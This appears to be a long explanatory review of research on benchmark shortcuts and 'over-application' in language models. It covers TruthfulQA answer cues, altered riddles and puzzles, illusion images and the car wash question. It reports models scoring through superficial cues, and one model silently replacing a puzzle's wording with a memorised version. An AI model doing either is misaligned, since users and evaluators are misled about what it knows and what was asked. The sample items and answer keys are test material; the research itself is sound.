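| Picking the odd one out | 73% |
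| Decision tree, in theory | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, as carried out by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |

The 79.6% is what a test taker would score by applying both tricks exactly as Turner's labels do. After a reader, Alex Cloud, pointed out a logical error behind some of the labels, Turner thought this figure and the 49.2% might be slightly too high. The 66.6% is firmer evidence, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to spot the implications and the odd ones out itself, without seeing the questions. For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 60% at its release, and the best result Turner and Kurzeja knew of in November 2024 was 80.8%.

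### The authors' reply

Evans, Chua and Lin, two of whom had written the original paper, responded the same month in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). They pointed out that the original scoring rated each answer separately, so a model could not compare them. They accepted that the newer practice of showing all the options might measure test-taking skill. Their replacement offers only the true answer and one false answer. They chose the false answers by hand to express the misconception, and matched them to the true ones in format and length where possible.

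They also looked for signs that models had been using the tricks. They argued that if the extra options helped, capable models should do better on the old version than on the new one. But nearly all of them did better on the new version, and scores on the two were very highly correlated. They concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version because future models might exploit the old one.

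This comparison would detect heavy use of the tricks but could miss moderate use, because guessing is easier on the new version, which has only two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. If it guesses blindly at the rest, it will score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old. If it instead used the odd-one-out trick on the rest and was right 73% of the time, its old score would rise to 89%, and the comparison would reveal the problem. If the tricks worked only 45% of the time, its old score would be 78%, which is nine points higher than with blind guessing but still below its score on the new version.

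### The cues that two options left behind

The true answers are still denials when there are only two options, although neither option can be the odd one out. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. When a benchmark had no separate training data, they trained on half of its items and tested on the other half. The model reached 83% on the new TruthfulQA. They said fewer options might even make the task easier.

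Some of that 83% may reflect knowledge rather than superficial cues. For example, a model can reject the false answer that you grow watermelons in your stomach without seeing the question. Training also taught the model what to look for, so its score shows only that the true and false answers are easy to tell apart.

To exclude knowledge, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a classifier that knows no facts. It receives six numbers for each answer:

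- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "no" or "nothing"
- how many negations it contains
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of different words, which falls when words repeat

The classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned from other items, adds up the results and predicts whether the answer is true. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers in the two-option version, where chance is 50%. It judged each answer separately, so this cue, unlike the odd-one-out trick, doesn't require comparing the options.

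Negation was the main cue separating true answers from false ones. A quarter of true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of false answers, and the word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%. The answers had been matched fairly well for length, averaging 9.4 words for true answers and 8.6 for false ones. Namjoo and colleagues concede that a negative answer is often the natural one to a question about a myth. The cue still lets a test taker earn points without knowing which claims are false.

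HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can detect invented answers, fared worse than TruthfulQA among the 14 benchmarks in the study. Its invented answers averaged 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. The same six features separated them with 94.4% accuracy.

### How Audit-Prune removes the cues

Namjoo and colleagues did not rewrite any answers, which would have meant checking their truth again. Their method, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. It measures the pattern by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and the full benchmark scored 0.715. The procedure is as follows:

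1. Train the classifier on all the pairs to obtain a weight for each feature, and note whether true answers have more or less of that feature on average.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it follows the overall pattern.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier and measure the AUC again.
4. Repeat the scoring and deletion until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
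5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC over the limit. Keep making passes until none can.

The score for a pair is

b = Σ |β| × |d|, counting only features where d and D have the same sign.

Here β is the classifier's weight for a feature, d is the true answer's value minus the false answer's value, and D is the same difference averaged over the whole set. Both differences are in units of the feature's standard deviation. A pair scores highly if its true answer opens with "Nothing" and its false answer has no negation. In the watermelon pair, the true answer is that the seeds pass through your digestive system. Negation adds nothing to this pair's score, and the true answer's two extra words add only a little.

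Retraining after each deletion is necessary because the pattern changes as pairs are removed. When the researchers scored the pairs only once and deleted them in order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With retraining, it fell to 0.528, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. The resulting TruthfulQA-476 keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 restored in the last step.

The deletions were uneven across topics. The cleaned set has 78 of the 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category but only 6 of the 22 on superstitions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition. "Nothing happens" is most often the right answer for superstitions, so removing the cue also removed much of what TruthfulQA was designed to test.

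The method also removes only the cues it measures, so a classifier with more than six features might still find a pattern. Like a choices-only test, it misses cues that depend on the question. For example, a model that recognises a familiar superstition can still choose the answer that rejects it, however the two answers are worded.

### A test with the cues reversed

The researchers next tested whether the pattern misleads systems that learn from TruthfulQA. They had a language model write new questions about misconceptions in which the false answer has the features of a typical true one, and checked the answers themselves. One question is whether juice cleanses detox the body. The true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and then hedges about the liver. The final set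 has 131 pairs of true and false answers.

Nine classifiers, built from existing language and text-encoding models, were each trained once on the full TruthfulQA and once on the cleaned set. On the reversed pairs, the classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% when trained on the full set and 45.0% when trained on the cleaned one. The one based on Phi-3.5-mini rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. Five of the nine improved significantly. Training on random sets of 476 pairs did not help the Llama classifier, so the cleaned set's smaller size does not explain that classifier's improvement.

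A score far below 50% means that a classifier had learned to rely on the wrong features, and Llama's 45.0% suggests that cleaning had not entirely fixed this. Some of the false answers are awkwardly worded, which may lower scores in general, but every classifier was tested on the same ones after both kinds of training. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to these features, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers' scores.

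This experiment used TruthfulQA as training material. It doesn't show that a language model relies on negation when someone simply asks it the questions.

### What the preserved ranking implies

For evidence about ordinary testing, Namjoo and colleagues ran 14 openly available models on the full benchmark and compared their ranking with the one from TruthfulQA-476. The Spearman correlation, which like Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.915. Some agreement was inevitable because TruthfulQA-476 is part of the full benchmark, so the researchers also drew 50 random sets of 476 pairs. The average correlation between these sets and the full benchmark was 0.961, and about 8% of the sets fell below 0.915. Deleting the most revealing pairs changed the ranking slightly more than random deletion usually does, but chance could explain the difference.

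If the cues had helped some models much more than others, those models should have dropped in the ranking when those pairs were removed. The cues therefore probably did little to distort comparisons among these 14 models. As with Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set, a stable ranking doesn't rule out inflated scores.

The result is also hard to extend to newer systems. None of the 14 models is a frontier model, and on the Ukrainian law exam, frontier models found cues that the others missed. The 14 models also differ widely in ability, from DistilGPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, to Qwen2.5 14B, which could hide a modest advantage gained from cues.

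## Riddles and puzzles with the trick taken out

A model can answer a riddle correctly without reading it carefully if it recognizes the riddle's form or has memorized the answer. To test for this, researchers change a few words so that the trick disappears and the straightforward answer becomes correct. A model that relies on form or memory will then answer as if the trick were still there.

### The cowboy who leaves on Monday

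In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so Friday can simply be the day of the week.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) use this pair to illustrate their method in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, keeping the structure and length much the same. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas. In another riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

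The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They recruited 100 adults through Princeton University, and each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers and judged whether each relied on an inventive reading, such as wordplay, or a literal one. A person who independently graded 240 of the answers largely agreed with the model's judgments.

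The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, described below.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
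| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Taking the trick out of the riddles made the models less accurate but people more accurate. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from seeing a trick that wasn't there. People made the opposite mistake, but less consistently, with 57.6% of their errors on real riddles coming from reading them literally.

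Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the real riddles and the worst on the altered ones. A benchmark of only real riddles, which measures *trick-only accuracy*, would have ranked Opus first without revealing the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a partial exception to the pattern, losing only 10 points while Opus lost 63.

The judgments about inventive and literal readings also allow a rough estimate of *selectivity*, or how much more often a model gives the trick answer when the trick is present than when it is absent. On average, the models used an inventive reading for 82.7% of real riddles and 49.7% of altered ones, a difference of 33 points. People used one for 63.3% of real riddles and 11.6% of altered ones, a difference of 52 points. By the researchers' estimates, the difference was about 94 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Opus. The average model therefore responded to the changed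 words, but not nearly often enough.

The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, but the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. People's low score on real riddles is therefore weak evidence that models are more inventive. The experiment also doesn't show how well people do on the altered version of a riddle they already know.

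Some of the altered riddles also have a valid inventive answer. For example, a cowboy who leaves on Monday could still own a horse called Friday. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but while grading they found that other answers also worked for some riddles, so their main results accept those too. When only the planned answer was accepted, the models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

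The researchers say that none of the models ran in thinking mode. They switched it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long replies kept timing out, and used the default settings for the rest. If any of those defaults allowed hidden reasoning, the comparison between models would be less fair than it looks.

The researchers also did not isolate the features that lead models to answer as if there were a trick. Nine of the altered riddles still ask how something is possible, which implies that it is surprising, and seven still end with "What am I?" Either wording might have this effect, and so might the cowboys and magicians. Telling which features matter would require versions that each change only one.

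### Memory and format

Models might also give the old answer because they remember it. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose that length because a shorter opening often failed to identify the riddle, while a longer one left little except a stock ending that a model could guess. They then measured how closely each continuation matched the original.

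All nine models could complete some riddles, including the one about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. The answer is an echo. In the altered version, it has a mouth, ears and a body, and the answer is a person. There were other riddles that no model could complete. Models that recalled more of the riddles tended to solve more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Models that reproduced a given riddle more closely were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model reproduced the riddle, its odds of success were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. For a model with average scores, this would mean a rise from about 85% to 89% on the original and a fall from about 51% to 44% on the altered version.

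This is good evidence that memory contributes to over-application, but memory probably isn't the whole explanation. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on the altered versions were more than 50 points apart, so a model can remember a riddle without repeating the original answer. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 could recite very few riddles and still missed about half of the altered ones.

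Those failures may not be due to the format, because the memory test counts only close matches to the original text. Qwen3.5 paraphrased many riddles it didn't reproduce word for word, and a model that can paraphrase a riddle may well have memorized its answer. Because the altered riddles all resemble existing ones, they can't fully separate the effect of format from that of recall. Newly written riddles, with and without a trick, would separate the two effects better because they wouldn't be in any model's training data.

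### The same logic in a different story

Another way to separate them is to keep the easy problem and change its description. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with the Unpuzzles dataset in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made small edits to 97 well-known logic puzzles so that each had an obvious answer.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

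They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2. The difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3, so its remainder on division by 3 never changes. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, so their difference would be a multiple of 3. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

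The altered puzzle, or unpuzzle, starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered "yes" but used the method of the original proof. It calculated a remainder that never changes, found that it did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. This doesn't follow, because such a remainder can show that an outcome is impossible but not that it is achievable. Gemini 1.5 Pro tried a similar approach and got the answer wrong.

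All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the unpuzzles and had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Human annotators also read solutions from eight of the models, looking for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. They found some in 34 to 80 of each model's 97 solutions. Between 14 and 40 of each model's solutions were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution, an error Malek and colleagues call delirium.

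One example is o1's answer to an altered version of the Linda problem, a famous test of judgement about probability. The original describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is the bank teller, because adding a condition can never make something more probable. The altered version says outright that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 explained the rule about added conditions and wrongly chose the bank teller.

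To check that the models could solve such easy problems, the researchers had o1 and a Gemini model rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting but the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles. GPT-4o improved most, from 33% to 52%, and o3 least, from 75% to 80%.

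The control is well designed, but the selection of items probably exaggerated the difference, because the researchers chose the unpuzzles partly for being hard for models and the rewritten versions partly for being easy. Writers of unpuzzles were instructed to check that large models still got them wrong, and to revise them if they didn't. The researchers kept a rewritten version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, and otherwise tried again.

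Two of the models that improved, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not used in the rewriting, so selection is less likely to explain all of the improvement. However, puzzles that o1 can solve may also be easier for other models, and Claude's improvement, from 55% to 63%, amounts to only about five puzzles. The solutions that annotators found copied from the original are stronger evidence of recall than the difference in scores.

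### Turning the new puzzle back into the old one

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly, but on the variations they sometimes changed the question to fit the answer they knew. The six commercial models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3) on the variations, and the five openly available models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

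One puzzle places an ant at each corner of a triangle. In the standard version, each ant randomly chooses a direction and walks along an edge, and the question is how likely a collision is. The ants avoid each other in only two of the eight equally likely combinations of directions, all clockwise or all anticlockwise, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variation, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide and the answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

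One of the models output that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the new wording and replaced it with the old. This is easier to defend than ignoring the condition, because "randomly pick the clockwise direction" is odd wording and could be a slip. The item therefore tests how a model handles an apparent mistake as well as whether it reads carefully.

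Other items still contain a trick. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge and without getting any of its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. A model can miss this by failing to find a new trick, which is different from seeing a trick where there is none. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variations to narrow the possible answers. For this one, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

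They also tried to prevent the errors with a stricter prompt, telling the model to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions, assume nothing the problem did not state and check the final answer against the question. This raised the five open models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 points. The best of them, Qwen2.5 7B, improved from 49.7% to 56.4%.

### Whether thinking helps

Reasoning models have more opportunity to notice that a puzzle has changed, but also to argue themselves into ignoring the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the paper's version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population stays the same. A model without long reasoning answered correctly, but a reasoning model dismissed that answer as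 trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence.

The rabbit puzzle comes from PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 simplified puzzles based on ten classic ideas. The researchers ran each question 16 times on each model. They could compare four of the models directly with thinking on and off.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
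| Qwen3 32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Turning thinking on clearly lowered accuracy for three of the models and made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check whether the models had misread the puzzles, the researchers asked another model to judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each reply whether it reflected the stated conditions. By this measure, 96% of Qwen3 32B's replies reflected the conditions with thinking on, and 84% did with it off. Among those replies, 38% were correct with thinking on and 74% with it off. The model seems to have understood the conditions at first and abandoned them later.

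Some of the answer keys may penalise long reasoning unfairly. One item adapts Hilbert's hotel, a thought experiment in which a full hotel with infinitely many rooms makes space by moving every guest to the next room. In the new version, a car arrives at an infinite garage that is only partly full, and the attendant must make space. The expected answer is to use an empty space. Moving every car along by one would also work, though it would be extremely laborious. In another item, the task is to find a scroll in as few inspections as possible when its position is already known. The expected answer is one, though zero is at least as defensible. In neither example does a model ignore a condition as plainly as in the rabbit example.

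Jang and colleagues also limited how long Qwen3 32B could reason about problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tightest limit raised its accuracy on altered problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. The limit therefore cut some unnecessary reasoning, but also much that the model needed. But longer reasoning sometimes helped on altered problems. On those from another mathematics benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 26.5% at low effort to 38.5% at high effort.

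In Unpuzzles and Phantom Recall, by contrast, reasoning models generally did better on the altered puzzles. But most of those comparisons are between different models. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for example, report a 30-point advantage for thinking from a comparison of o3 with GPT-4o. o3 is also newer and was trained differently, so thinking may account for only part of the gap.

A closer pair in Unpuzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version, shows the reverse. On the 64 puzzles with a rewritten version, they scored almost the same on the originals, 67% and 66%, but the thinking version scored 36% on the unpuzzles, against 53% for Flash. The gap was no smaller on the rewritten versions, where the thinking version scored 48% and Flash 70%. Since those have unfamiliar wording, the gap can't come mainly from recognising a famous puzzle. The thinking version may have more general trouble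 with easy questions.

These results don't support a general rule that thinking either prevents over-application or causes it. The evidence that thinking can increase it is stronger because it compares the same models with thinking on and off, but it covers only four models from 2025 and ten puzzle ideas. The riddle study includes newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not with thinking on. The closest evidence for a 2026 model tested both ways comes from tests with pictures.

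### Pictures that only look like illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew the same figure with lines of obviously different lengths and asked which was longer. He made similar versions of nine other famous images, including a plain duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. He calls these images illusion-illusions and compares them with the altered puzzles that language models get wrong.

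Ullman showed the images to eight models that can answer questions about images. The three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also reported most of the counterparts as illusions. They even reported illusions in some of the simple drawings that he had included only to check that the models could compare lengths or shades.

Ullman then added a framing cue, a phrase at the start of each question that called the image a visual illusion. The three models now reported all or nearly all of the counterparts as illusions. The phrase was false, so some of the additional errors may come from believing the user instead of from failing to examine the image. That doesn't explain the errors with the neutral question. The experiment used only ten images, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

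More recent models have similar difficulties. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models often answer correctly about classic illusions but give the same answer when the features behind the illusion are inverted, although people can easily see the change.

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking off and on. He drew new versions of 25 illusions, and control images that lacked the features responsible for the effect. The models usually answered correctly on most of the controls. For example, they consistently called the Müller-Lyer lines equal when there were no arrowheads. But for five of the figures, the models gave the illusion answer on the controls too. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs create the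 impression of a triangle that isn't there. The impression disappears when the notches face outward, but both models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time, with thinking on or off.

When Watanabe asked which line looked longer, the models often gave the illusion answer, even when he had just told them that the lines were equal. That reply isn't necessarily wrong, since people still see a difference after measuring the lines. When he asked which line was actually longer, illusion answers fell to 13% for Haiku without thinking and to 3% or less in the other three settings.

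The models may have compared the lines more carefully when asked for the physical fact. But "actually" can also hint that appearances are misleading, which in a famous illusion points to the answer "the same". Watanabe showed that the models could usually detect a real difference of 10%, but he reports this for the neutral question and for images without the misleading features. Using "actually" in a question about lines that have arrowheads and really differ would test more directly whether the models compared the lines or relied on the hint.

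### Whether it is reasonable to expect a trick

Most questions that look like riddles do contain a trick, so a model that has learned to expect one has learned something true. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational statistical inference and not a failure. They reply that the models do not check whether the content of the question calls for an inventive answer, and that this finding holds whether one calls the behavior pattern matching or rational inference.

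The reply is persuasive for the cowboy riddle. Expecting a trick justifies looking for one, but not keeping an explanation the question no longer needs. Counting three days from Friday takes almost no effort, and most people in the study managed this kind of check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that a model can recall the riddles well and still usually detect when the trick is gone.

But the researchers go too far when they say that models do not evaluate the content. Changing a few words reduced the share of inventive readings from 82.7% to 49.7%, so the content often affected the models' answers. The data are consistent with a strong expectation that the text sometimes overrides, much more readily in some models than in others.

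The objection also has more force when the altered question looks like a mistake. Someone who asks about ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" may have miscopied a famous puzzle, and a helpful reply might point this out and solve both versions. The tests leave little room for such a reply. Fascendini and colleagues asked for a single definitive answer and excluded replies whose approach was ambiguous, while Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave no credit for partly correct answers. A reply that questions the wording shows that the model at least detected it, which may not be true when a model repeats the old solution. Scoring only final answers doesn't distinguish between these cases.

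This defence depends on how often riddles contain tricks, so it would not excuse a model that also answered ordinary requests for advice as if they contained tricks.

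## The car wash question and tests that remove its hidden condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

The question has a hidden condition, an unstated requirement that rules out the obvious answer. It doesn't look like a riddle, though, and the chatbots missed the condition. On the altered riddles, models had made the opposite mistake of finding tricks that weren't there. When researchers later removed the hidden condition from questions of this kind, they found that many models made both mistakes.

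### One question for 53 models and 10,000 people

Within days the software company Opper published a larger test, described in Felix Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper sells access to many developers' models through a single service, so it had a commercial interest in the attention. It asked 53 models the question and required each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

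The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times out of ten. A perfect score on one question is therefore a poor guide to general ability.

Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In ten reruns it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still chose "walk".

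Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose "drive". This suggests that people easily make the mistake too, at least when they answer quickly. But nobody asked them a similar question whose answer was "walk", so the figure doesn't show how many realized the car had to be at the car wash and how many would have chosen "drive" anyway. Wunderlich ends by recommending that developers give models examples and background information, which Opper's product helps them do, but the car wash test didn't measure whether this helps.

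In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically small or had their thinking mode switched off. The blogger chorrocks tested consumer chat apps in May 2026 and found some support for this in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 were right. However, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong either way, and most of these results come from a single try.

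By then a correct answer was harder to interpret, because the question was famous and some of the models that passed may have learned its answer. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky went too far in saying that people could no longer reproduce the failure because models had learned the example from Reddit, since 21 of the 51 new runs in May still failed.

### Prompts that fixed the answer, and one that undid the fix

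Developers can also try to prevent the mistake by changing the instructions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six conditions, asking the question 20 times in each, with the distance changed to 100 metres. With no instructions, the model was never right. When Jo told it to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, a job interview method known as STAR, it was right 17 times. When Jo instead told it that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, it was right only six times. With both, it was right 19 times.

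In all 17 correct replies, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had described the task mainly in terms of the person. This suggests that STAR helped by bringing the car into the reasoning, and not merely by making the model favour driving. However, Jo asked only this one question, and a similar question with the answer "walk" would have tested that explanation more directly.

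The gain did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 tries with the short STAR prompt. Jo then tried an interview-coaching product's 60-line prompt, which contained the same four steps among many other instructions. The model was right in none of 20 tries with one user's profile and in six of 20 with another's.

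According to Jo, instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it had reasoned. In a separate trial, one reply began "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving.

This can't be the whole explanation. A text search of the 20 replies with the first profile found no mention of the hidden condition, so in those replies the model didn't work out the right answer even late in the reply. The long prompt also included instructions to answer as a candidate in a job interview, usually in 30 to 60 words, and Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have done well on its own.

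The results with the second profile are more puzzling. Six replies recommended driving and seven mentioned the hidden condition, but only two did both. Unless the text search missed something, four of the six correct answers gave no sign that the model had noticed why driving was necessary.

### Larger collections of the same kind of trick

Two benchmarks extended the idea to many more questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions of 20 types. One type works like the car wash question. For example, someone who needs a boat repaired asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40% on this type, which tied for the hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the best overall score, 80.3%. Tang intended the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test people on them.

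*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher test. Its 1,145 items ask for plans or calculations based on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it on 54.8% of the items. On 44% of the items, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but did the task anyway. The researchers selected items that a strong model had failed, so the scores do not indicate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

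Every item in both benchmarks contains a trick, so neither can reveal over-application.

### Two routes to the answer "drive"

A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the safer or more thorough option on this sort of question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities by changing the errand. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home and the better answer is "walk". A model that inferred the condition will change its answer, while one that relies on the general tendency will still answer "drive".

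The two questions form a matched pair. To score a model on many such pairs, let p_A be the probability that it chooses the action required by the hidden condition, such as driving, when the condition applies. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses that same action once the researchers have removed the condition. Then p_A is the model's trick-only accuracy, p_R is its rate of over-application, and 1 − p_A is the rate at which it misses the condition. Selectivity is

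S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always answers correctly has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, although its trick-only accuracy is perfect. A model that always says "walk" also scores 0, as does one that flips a coin.

Selectivity can be converted into an ordinary accuracy score by averaging the model's accuracy on the two versions:

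B = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2.

Li and colleagues call this selective balanced accuracy. Subtracting it from trick-only accuracy shows how far a test without matched questions misjudges the model:

p_A − B = ½p_A − ½(1 − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)].

The gap is half the difference between the over-application rate and the miss rate. Trick-only accuracy overstates the performance of a model that over-applies conditions more often than it misses them, and understates it for a model that misses them more often.

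Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18 on the researchers' final benchmark, which gives a selectivity of 0.82, a balanced accuracy of 0.91 and a gap of ½(0.18 − 0) = 0.09. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only trick questions, even though it chose the wrong action on 18% of the matched questions.

### How distance changes the answer

Li and colleagues first studied the car wash question in detail with seven openly available models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI. With these they could calculate how likely each model was to answer "walk" or "drive" without waiting for it to write anything. Their score is

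s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. A score of 2.2 means that "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". At 100 metres, six of the models favoured walking on all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but distance should make no difference for the car wash. If the hidden condition determined the answer, the car wash scores would form a flat line below zero.

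For every model, the car wash scores fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee scores did, but they were lower throughout. The table gives the shortest distance tested at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3 14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3 32B | 5 km | 2 km |
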